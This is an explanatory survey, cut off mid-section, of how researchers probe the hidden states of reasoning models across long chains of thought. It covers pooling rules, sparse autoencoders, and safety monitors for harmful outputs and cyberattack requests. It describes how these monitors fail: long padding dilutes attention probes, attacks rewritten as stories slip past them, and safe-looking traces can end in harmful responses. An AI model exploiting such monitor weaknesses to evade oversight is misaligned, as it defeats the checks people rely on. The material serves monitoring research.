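# Reading a language model's internal state through a long chain of reasoning

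## What is the internal state of a model that reasons in text?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. While the model writes, it also computes long lists of numbers that don't appear in the text. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these numbers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model has settled on an answer, whether that answer is right, or whether the model is about to go back over its work. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026. Most of it also uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and tests them on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

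### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector after each layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, so a model with 40 layers computes 40 hidden states for every token. An output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

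Tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query vector q for the current token and compares it with the key kᵢ of every earlier token i. It then computes a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' values, Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the weight aᵢ is large if q·kᵢ is large. The model stores the keys and values in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) explains.

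Information can only move upwards through the model's layers. At layer 20, a token has access to what earlier tokens had computed by layer 20, but not to what they computed in higher layers. If the model computes a result at layer 35 of an earlier token, the lower layers of later tokens can't use it until the model writes it down, because written tokens are fed back in at the bottom layer.

Older recurrent networks carry their memory from word to word in one vector of fixed size. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such vector. The nearest equivalent is what *Trace as State* (2026) calls the working state, which consists of the current position and the keys and values of every layer, and grows with each token. Some recent hybrids do keep a state of fixed size in most of their layers, as *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) notes.

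Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, go further and argue that only the text persists. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can read a whiteboard and add one word to it before each reset. On this account, the attention cache saves computation but holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens. This is correct as a point about information, and *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the similar point that the complete input of a deterministic model constrains all the hidden states that follow. But the digits of a large number also determine its prime factors, which nobody can see just by looking at the digits. Hidden states are worth reading because they can show which facts implied by the text the model has already computed.

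### Reasoning models and their traces

Ordinary language models can also show their working if a user asks for it. Reasoning models do so because developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards traces ending in correct answers. OpenAI's o1 came first, but the company kept its traces private. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released R1 with its parameters and full traces. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that the traces have a regular structure. R1 defines the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim solution. It then re-examines that solution several times, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively", before it answers.

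DeepSeek also distilled R1's abilities into smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are convenient to study, and several works use them, including *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Commercial models are harder to study because outsiders cannot record their hidden states. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because their interfaces return only summaries of the reasoning traces.

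Trace length varies widely with the model and the question. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models spend hundreds of tokens on average even on questions as simple as what the capital of Australia is. In *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way of grading reasoning, the mean trace length ranges from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. Traces are much longer on competition mathematics, and according to The Decoder, a 2025 update to R1 raised its average on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, from 12,000 tokens per question to 23,000.

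### How information lasts from one token to the next

Without a memory vector, a model has to keep the facts it needs later in some other way. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses arithmetic problems small enough to show the possible ways. One problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, what is A?" The model replies with the trace "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B ...". The value of B has to get from the place where the model adds 2 and 3 to the place where it adds 1 and 5.

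The model could work the fact out again at every token. The hidden states at the comma after "B = 5", at the next "A" and at the next "=" would then all contain a component that stands for "B is 5". This would be the easiest case to read, because one could run the same probe anywhere in the trace and average the results. But a model may not do this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions such as desperation and calm. They found that the representations tracked whichever emotion mattered for the text at that token, and they found no persistent activity that held a character's emotional state. The model could still recover that state by attending to earlier tokens.

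A model can also store a fact at one token and fetch it when needed. For example, the value 5 might be stored in the hidden state of the "3" that completes "B = 2 + 3", and later tokens would show no sign of it until the model has to fill in "A = 1 +". Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a similar mechanism in short stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. The final token first holds a pointer that encodes the correct drink's place in the order of the story, and attention then uses the pointer to retrieve the drink itself. When the researchers transplanted the pointer from another story, the model named a drink that was wrong for both stories, because the transplanted pointer led to the wrong place in the original one. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer was present in layers 34 to 52, and the drink arrived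 at the final token only after layer 56. A probe at another token, or at the final token a few layers earlier, would have missed a fact that was available to the model. To read such facts, a reader has to find the token that stores them or build a probe that can attend over many tokens.

Alternatively, nothing may last except the written "5", which the model rereads. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this on a small model that they had fine-tuned for long multiplication and a grid puzzle. They replaced one number in the trace with a random one and let the model continue. In one case they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451. When the step was a multiplication by 1, however, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered carry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026),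 in *Reasoning as State Transition*, studied longer traces. Correct answers became easier to read from the hidden states as reasoning went on, but a string of dots of the same length, or a trace about an unrelated problem, did not help. Editing the text is the natural way to test whether it carries the fact. If it does, the places to look are the text itself and the hidden states just before the model writes the crucial token.

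One trace can mix all of these. In the arithmetic problems, Kudo and colleagues found that each step depended mainly on recent material: the equation in progress, the last equation that supplied the inputs, or the last one that stated the value directly.

### Tools for reading and changing a hidden state

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the language model as it is. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A direction that stands for one property is a feature. That such directions exist for many concepts is an assumption with a good deal of support; *Geometrically Disentangling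 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) discusses it under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks cases, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the probe's outputs match actual frequencies. If a calibrated probe outputs 0.8 on a hundred cases, the property holds in about eighty of them. Doubling every raw score would throw off the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

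The logit lens passes a hidden state from a middle layer through the model's own output layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training because it uses the existing output layer. The method also works on a feature. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to their "desperate" direction, the highest-scoring tokens included "urgent" and "bankrupt".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels, whereas a probe finds only the property that its labels describe. The SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, one for each feature, and approximates each hidden state as h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant vector and nearly all the strengths f are zero at any one token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by inspecting the texts on which it is strong. The standard SAE treats every token separately, a limit that some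 newer designs try to remove.

In other methods, researchers intervene on the hidden states and check whether the output changes. Steering adds a vector, often a feature direction, to the hidden states while the model generates text. Activation patching replaces some hidden states with those from a run on a different problem, as in the experiment with the transplanted pointer. Ablation removes a feature from the hidden states.

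### Information that is decodable and information that the model uses

Interventions matter because a successful probe shows only that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it. Whether the model uses that information to produce its output is a separate question. The arithmetic problems show the gap plainly. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable. Before Qwen2.5-7B had begun its trace, the best probe already recovered B about half the time, against 18% for A; during the trace both figures rose to nearly 100%. The early reading of B looks like a head start on the calculation. But when the researchers patched the hidden states over "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement, the "5" that the model later wrote hardly ever changed. Patching the same equation inside the trace did change it. (Some other model families showed a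 weak effect from the problem statement.)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives several reasons why a probe can do well on information that plays no part in the output. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, or later layers may ignore what it finds. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise. To guard against this, researchers use control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it scores well there too, its success on the real labels means little.

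Even a sound probe can rely on different features from those that most affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used an SAE to break down a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and compared the features the probe weighted most with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. A model can also fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer picked the correct value from roughly 50 candidates 73.9% of the time.

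Sometimes reading a direction and intervening on it give consistent results. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activation along a "blissful" direction correlated with how strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred an activity (r = 0.71), and steering with that direction raised the preference scores of the steered activities. Across 35 emotion directions, the stronger the correlation, the larger the effect of steering (r = 0.85). These combined results are much better evidence that the model uses these directions than the correlation with preference alone.

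A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, probes on single tokens of Gemma-3-27B could barely predict the correct option in two-way questions until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260 tokens. The post concludes that the model probably assembles its answer at the end by attending over the whole trace. That may be right, but single-token probes would give the same result if a partial answer had existed earlier, spread over many tokens.

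A signal decoded from the model's internal state is enough to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, as long as its correlation with wrong answers holds on new problems. But explaining why the model gave an answer requires evidence that the model used the decoded information to produce it.

### Why long traces are harder than short answers

For a short answer, a researcher can take one hidden state, typically at the last token of the question, and pair it with one label. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens has 5,000 hidden states at every layer. A probe that raises a false alarm on one token in a thousand would raise about five per trace, so the verdict on a trace depends heavily on how the probe's outputs are combined.

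The quantity being measured also changes during reasoning, so an early reading can be accurate when it is taken and still be a poor predictor of the final answer. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the probability a probe gave to the correct answer predicted whether the model would solve the problem. On difficult problems, the AUROC was between 51% and 59% before the reasoning began and between 62% and 90% after it. Readings from before and after the trace were only weakly correlated. On an easy deduction task, where the first reading was nearly perfect, the probes generally became less accurate as the trace went on.

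Labels are the other difficulty. An answer can be marked right or wrong only when the trace is over, and the simplest training method applies that one label to every token, including those written before the model made its mistake. Researchers can obtain labels along the way by cutting the trace and forcing an answer, but this takes many extra runs. More tokens also don't provide proportionately more data. The experiment on Gemma-3-27B had 50,000 hidden states, 100 from each of 500 questions, but its author counted only 500 independent samples, against about 5,000 numbers in each hidden state. With so few samples a probe overfits easily, and if tokens from one trace are in both the training and test sets, it can score well just by recognising the question.

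## How are thousands of per-token readings combined into one?

Pooling combines a probe's scores for all the tokens of a trace into a single result. The simplest rules work directly on the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, while others combine the hidden states first and then score the combination. The order of scoring and combining makes no difference for a linear probe with a plain average, because averaging the scores w·hᵢ gives the same number as scoring the average hidden state, but it does matter with a maximum, especially for probes that run while the model is still writing.

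### The last token, the mean and the maximum

The simplest rule is to keep the last score, sₙ, and ignore the rest. This is reasonable to try because the last token can attend to everything before it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested this rule on seven reasoning models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden states over the prompt and the reasoning trace, and predicted whether a separate classifier, WildGuard, would label the response that followed as harmful. Last-token probes did worst in all 28 comparisons (seven models, each with four kinds of training data). Their average AUROC was 72.0%, against 91.3% for the mean over all tokens and 92.5% for the maximum.

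The last token probably does worse because its score is unstable. The score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so stopping a few tokens earlier could reverse the verdict. The mean and last-token probes both used a simple statistical classifier at each layer, so pooling explains the 19-point gap between them. The maximum was used with a larger neural network, which could account for the further point or so between the mean and the maximum.

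The mean is (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n and the maximum is the largest sᵢ. They fail in opposite ways. Suppose that a 4,000-token trace contains one telling passage of 20 adjacent tokens, each scoring 0.9, while every other token scores 0.05. The mean is

(20 × 0.9 + 3,980 × 0.05) / 4,000 ≈ 0.054.

Without the passage, the mean would be 0.05, so the passage barely changes it. The maximum is 0.9, which makes the passage easy to detect. But suppose each token of a harmless 4,000-token trace has an independent 0.1% chance of scoring 0.9 by accident. The chance that no token does so is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, so a maximum rule would falsely flag about 98% of such traces. It would falsely flag less than 10% of harmless 100-token texts, so a threshold that works well on short texts can be useless on long ones.

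How much averaging weakens the signal depends on how many tokens carry it. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B: the last token, the mean, the maximum, the maximum of rolling means, and two weighted averages, softmax and attention. They credit attention pooling to Kantamneni and colleagues and, as far as they knew, were the first to use softmax pooling or the maximum of rolling means with probes. The probes had to detect conversations in which a model's output might lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained them on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets.

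The mean and the two weighted averages were the three best rules there, and using the last token alone was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas the maximum depends on whichever token looks most alarming. The maximum rules came close to the others only on a medical dataset, where single words may have been enough to reveal the stakes.

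### Averaging over a short window

A compromise is to average over w neighbouring tokens and take the largest average:

mₜ = (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w, score = maxₜ mₜ.

With a window of 10 tokens, the 20-token passage in the example still scores 0.9, because some windows lie entirely inside it. A single false reading of 0.9 among ordinary tokens raises its window's average to only (0.9 + 9 × 0.05)/10 = 0.135. A window would exceed 0.5 only if at least six of its ten tokens gave false readings. If false readings are independent, the chance of this anywhere in the trace is less than one in a trillion.

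Real misfires aren't independent. Hidden states carry context forward, so a harmless discussion of explosives could raise the score for a whole sentence, and the window would then do no better than the plain maximum. The choice of length matters too. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. In the example, such a window is twice as long as the telling passage, and its best average is 0.475, which falls just short of a threshold of 0.5. The window should be about as long as the passages it is meant to find, and one rarely knows their length in advance. (Some newer SAEs instead build averaging over tokens into the feature itself.)

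### Weights learned by the probe

In attention pooling, the probe learns which tokens should count. It has two learned vectors, a query q and a value v:

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ), score = Σᵢ aᵢ (v·hᵢ).

The value vector measures the property at each token, and the query vector sets how much weight the token gets. This is the same arithmetic as attention inside the language model, except that the query vector stays fixed after training. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads. Softmax pooling is simpler because each token's score also determines its weight, so high-scoring tokens count for more. The combined score lies between the mean and the maximum of the token scores.

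Attention pooling was the best rule on McKenzie and colleagues' development data, though softmax did slightly better on the final tests. Attention pooling still made mistakes. In one prompt, the value vector correctly gave the word "jammer" a high score, but the query vector put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes. When another prompt asked whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors, the probe rated it as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before asking how to harass people on the street could also lower the score. The probe therefore still had versions of both earlier problems, false alarms from single words and signals diluted by other text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught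 43% of the high-stakes ones, against 55% for the best language model reading the text.

Learned weights made probes much more accurate at predicting a model's final answer from its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose in a multiple-choice test. At each point in the trace, a linear probe read only the current token, while an attention probe combined all the tokens so far using learned weights. Averaged over every position, the best linear probe was right 31.9% of the time, barely above the chance level of about 28%. The best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, often before the text revealed the answer. Both did best at the same layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap.

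Boppana and colleagues' explanation is that R1 updates its answer at particular tokens and doesn't keep a copy at every one. A probe that reads an arbitrary token, perhaps in the middle of a chemical formula, therefore finds little about the final choice. The attention probe can learn to recognise the informative tokens and use them from any later position. The researchers also trained it on traces cut off at random points, so that it couldn't rely on the answer being near the end. The linear probe improved slightly towards the end of the trace, which is expected if the answer is present in the hidden states shortly before the model writes it.

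Single-token probes on Gemma-3-27B fail until late in the trace, possibly for the same reason. In R1, at least, such probes fail even when the answer can already be read from earlier tokens.

The comparison has two caveats. The researchers tuned the training settings on attention probes and reused those settings for the linear probes, which might have done somewhat better with their own. They also cite an attention probe trained on random labels, which scored 28.2%, as evidence that the real probe reads out information rather than working out the answer itself. This is weak evidence, because random labels contain nothing that could help on new questions, so a probe trained on them would score at chance however powerful it was. Stronger evidence is that the probe trained on general-knowledge questions was right 67.8% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without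 retraining. Neither caveat seems large enough to explain a gap of 56 points.

### Why long inputs defeat softmax attention

The attention weights have to sum to 1, so the same telling tokens get a smaller share of the weight as a text grows. Suppose that in the 4,000-token example the probe gives each telling token 200 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 20 telling tokens then hold about half the total weight, and the pooled score is 0.48. In a 20,000-token trace with the same passage, the score falls to 0.19. In a text of a million tokens it is 0.053, hardly different from the background.

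Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes without long inputs and set the thresholds on short prompts. For the long tests, they surrounded short requests with whole code repositories, up to roughly a million tokens. The softmax attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long inputs. The researchers describe its fault as overtriggering, but with these error rates it triggered too rarely, which fits the dilution in the example.

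Their first remedy, MultiMax, drops the weights altogether. A small neural network turns each hidden state into a vector yᵢ, and each head h takes its highest-scoring token:

score = Σₕ maxᵢ (vₕ·yᵢ).

Nothing in this formula shrinks when harmless text surrounds an attack. But it has the weakness of every maximum, since a longer text offers more chances of a stray high score. The second remedy, rolling attention, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest window:

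v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ over the ten tokens ending at t, score = maxₜ v̄ₜ.

Here aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ is its score. The weights are normalised over only ten tokens at a time, so text elsewhere can't dilute the signal from a relevant passage, and an isolated high-scoring token can trigger an alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours.

The table gives error rates from Kramár and colleagues. The last column is a weighted average over all nine of their tests, which also include short attacks, conversations and attempts to disguise an attack. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

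| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Softmax attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Softmax attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
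| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean and the maximum fail here, as expected from the arithmetic. The moving average in the second row is eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁, which gives half its weight to the current token. In the example, a single stray 0.9 would lift it to 0.475, so it filters out very little. MultiMax got worse with more heads, and a version with 20 flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. MultiMax also gave false alarms on 44% of those inputs when the researchers trained a probe with softmax attention and switched to maxima only afterwards.

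Training on long inputs also fixed softmax attention, but it made training 22 times as expensive, mostly because the hidden states of million-token texts don't fit in the chips' memory. Rolling attention reached nearly the same error when trained on short examples. An automated search gave some independent support for using maxima. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs, starting from a softmax attention probe. The search arrived at a variant of MultiMax by itself. Its final design, which uses both the largest and the smallest value over the text, was statistically indistinguishable from rolling attention.

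On short texts, the choice between these designs hardly matters. Kramár and colleagues also tested them on Gemma-2-9B with datasets where the training and test texts were alike. Softmax attention scored highest, with MultiMax and rolling attention within about half a percentage point. The new rules are useful because they keep working when the text is much longer than anything in the training data.

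Probes are cheap to run because the language model has already computed the hidden states. The researchers estimated that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. They also tested combined systems in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. Error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of inputs. A combined system could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlapped. Better pooling did little against disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, rolling attention missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

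These tests cover what users send to a model, not reasoning traces. Few traces come near a million tokens, and a model's own reasoning is more uniform than an attack hidden in somebody else's code. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison on four of their reasoning models, replacing only the probe's maximum with learned attention. On Aegis, a safety dataset that the probes were not trained on, AUROC rose from 73.3% to 79.1% for the Llama model and fell from 72.5% to 47.1% for Qwen3-14B. It barely changed for the other two. But most of the traces in their safety tests had fewer than about 700 tokens, so the tests were unlikely to reveal dilution. On this evidence, no one rule is clearly best for reasoning traces, but all the comparisons count against reading a single token.

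### Scores that update while the model writes

A monitor that can stop a model in the middle of its reasoning needs a pooled score at every token. A running mean is easy to update, but each new token changes it less as the trace grows. After 2,000 readings of 0.05, the 20-token passage would raise the mean only to 0.058. A running maximum reacts at once but never falls, so one stray high reading at token 300 would keep the score high until the end.

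At first sight attention pooling looks expensive to run live, because each new token changes all the weights. Kramár and colleagues show that it isn't. For each head, one keeps the current average A and the sum Z of all the unnormalised weights so far. When a token arrives with query score r and value u, the update is

Z ← Z + eʳ, A ← A + (eʳ/Z)(u − A).

The probe can then discard the token's hidden state. Total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and memory use stays constant. Rolling attention needs to store only the last ten tokens and the best window so far.

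Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a cumulative maximum that can still move in both directions, because they take the maximum before scoring. A small neural network φ turns each hidden state into 256 numbers, and for each of these the probe remembers the largest value so far:

uₜ = max of φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ), entry by entry, scoreₜ = w·uₜ + b.

The entries of uₜ can only rise, but some of the weights in w are negative, so the score can fall. If there were just two entries, with weights 1 and −1, a change in u from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.9) would lower the score from 0.7 to −0.1. Later signs that the model is going to refuse can therefore outweigh an early sign of harmful intent. But because no entry can fall, the score might not track a trace that changes direction several times.

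The probe computes such a score at every second layer, starting roughly a third of the way up in the smaller models and about halfway up in the larger ones. A final learned layer combines these scores into one probability per token, and these probabilities form a curve called the probe trajectory.

### Information in the shape of the trajectory

Reading such a curve only at its end is still a way of discarding most of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues therefore computed 55 features of each trajectory and trained a second classifier on them, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Some features are ordinary summaries, such as the mean, the variance and the final value. Others describe the shape:

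- the slope of the curve and the differences between its first, middle and last thirds
- the largest fall from an earlier peak, a measure borrowed from finance
- the jump at the boundary between the prompt and the trace
- the longest run of tokens above 0.7 or 0.9
- how often the curve crosses its own mean

The trajectory classifier was compared with the static probe, which reads the same cumulative maximum once, at the end of the trace. Training on each of four safety datasets and testing on each, for seven models, gave 112 cases. In the 34 cases where the static probe had an AUROC below 70%, the trajectory classifier improved on it every time, by 21.7 points on average. In the 29 cases between 70% and 80%, it gained 6.8 points. In the 49 cases above 80%, the average gain was zero, with 17 significant improvements and 14 significant losses.

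Trajectories therefore seem most useful when a probe has to work on unfamiliar data, but some of this pattern would appear anyway. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so a low static score almost guarantees a larger gain. The worst static probes also ranked responses backwards. On Aegis, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7%, which means that it usually ranked safe responses as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its ranking would have given 69.3%. The trajectory classifier reached 80.2%, a gain of 49 points over the original probe and 11 points over the reversed one. The trajectory classifier also had an advantage in its training data, because it was trained on examples labelled by how the models actually responded, whereas the underlying probe was trained only on existing texts inserted into a template.

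The choice of features matters less. Catch22, a public collection of standard time-series features, did about as well as the 55 hand-picked ones, and a neural network that took the curves directly as input did about as well or slightly worse.

Mathematics was harder. Static probes for wrong answers had AUROCs of 66% to 76% on MATH (competition problems) and 31% to 76% on GSM8K (school word problems). Some of the GSM8K errors were formatting errors, because the Llama model often wrote its answers in a form that the marking script rejected. When the researchers trained the trajectory classifier on six of the seven subject areas in MATH and tested it on the seventh, it gained 6.3 points on average but lost 3.4 points for the Llama model. Training on one dataset and testing on the other brought no gain for the five Llama and Qwen models. The two Gemma models, which again had the weakest static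 probes, gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K.

The two tasks also had no overlap in their ten most important features. The most useful features for detecting harmful responses described where the curve ended up, such as how its final value compared with its peak, while those for detecting wrong answers described how unsteady the curve was. This may be why classifiers need a different summary of the curve for each property, and it is evidence against using one summary for all of them.

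How much of a trace a monitor needs depends on whether you measure it as a percentage or in tokens. For detecting errors in mathematics, the first 5% of a trace gave an average AUROC of 85.7%, no worse than the 84.2% from the whole trace, while harm detection improved from 90.6% with the first 5% to 94.4% with the whole trace. But when the cut was a fixed number of tokens, harm detection levelled off at about 1,000, while error detection was still improving at 4,000. The mathematics traces vary far more in length, so 5% might be 20 tokens of one trace and 130 of another. The final length of a trace isn't known while a monitor is running live, so the monitor can't cut it at 5%. A percentage cut also reveals something about length, because 5% of a longer trace is more tokens, and features such as the number of peaks could reflect this. The researchers removed the token count from the features,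 and they argue that length doesn't explain the result.

### Safe-looking traces that end in harmful responses

Internal readings would be most valuable where the written reasoning misleads. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that in 3% to 12% of their samples, depending on the model and dataset, the trace looked safe but the response was harmful. They collected 508 such cases and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses. The static probe caught 38.4% of the cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

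In 1,000 exchanges, of which 30 are such cases and 900 have safe responses, either detector would catch about 12 of the 30 and raise 45 false alarms. That could be good enough for choosing which exchanges to examine more closely, but not for blocking responses automatically. It is also far worse than one would expect from the average AUROCs of over 90%, because those averages include many cases where the trace makes the outcome obvious.

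Some cases are less clear-cut than their labels. In one, a user asked for prank call ideas. Qwen3-4B wrote in its trace that the ideas should be harmless, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help. WildGuard labelled the trace safe and the response harmful. The model may simply have misjudged what counts as a harmless prank, in which case there was no harmful intent for a probe to detect.

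## Can a feature be learned that lasts longer than one token?

A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for in a trace can't train a probe, but can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary SAE encodes every token separately, which makes its output hard to survey. With 128 features active at each token, a 5,000-token trace yields 640,000 readings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many of these features as "boring", because they follow syntax or particular words.

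A feature that seems to represent backtracking may only respond to words that often accompany it. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Please wait by the entrance", which contains a typical backtracking word but involves no backtracking. It also gives "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which expresses backtracking without that word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

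The training objective encourages features that last only one token, because much of the hidden state an SAE has to reconstruct concerns the current word and the next one. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 change the training so that features describe a longer stretch of text.

### Features that agree on neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that the topic of a text changes slowly, while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the SAE's dictionary for high-level features. These features must reconstruct the hidden state as well as they can alone, and the other 80% help to fill in what is missing. An extra term in the loss makes the high-level features similar on adjacent tokens. If zₜ lists their strengths at token t, and s is the cosine similarity of two such lists, the main part of this term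 is

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zⱼ) ].

The sum runs over zₜ₋₁ and the corresponding tokens from the other texts in the training batch, so the loss is low only when zₜ resembles zₜ₋₁ more than it resembles the tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the features could agree perfectly from one token to the next by never changing.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. These SAEs reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as ordinary ones, explaining 94% of the variance on Pythia and 75% on Gemma, compared with 95% and 76%. Their high-level features changed more smoothly. On a measure based on each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, they scored 0.09 on Pythia and 0.10 on Gemma, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.13 on both.

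In one demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features mostly changed where the texts met, but some stayed active in later, unrelated passages. They suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. This is plausible because a trained Temporal SAE reads only one hidden state at a time and has no memory of its own, so something in the later hidden states must be activating the feature. However, the feature could also be broader than its label.

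A feature that agrees across neighbouring tokens won't necessarily last long, since nothing in the loss rewards it for lasting 500 tokens. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead, probes became 11 percentage points better at identifying which text a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs and found no clear difference in how long signals lasted between the high-level and low-level groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to follow reasoning features during reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reasoning unfolds over many tokens. This is a good reason to avoid an ordinary SAE, but smoothness alone isn't evidence that a feature follows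 a line of reasoning.

### What the context predicts and what is new

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object to ordinary SAEs on statistical grounds. An SAE's loss adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty R(zₜ) over all tokens. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to assuming that

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−cR(z₁)) × … × exp(−cR(z_T)),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. A product of this kind means that the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next. Real hidden states are very different. Lubana and colleagues found that a window of up to 100 preceding states accounted for as much as 80% of the variance in the current one.

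Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each hidden state into two parts:

xₜ = pₜ + nₜ.

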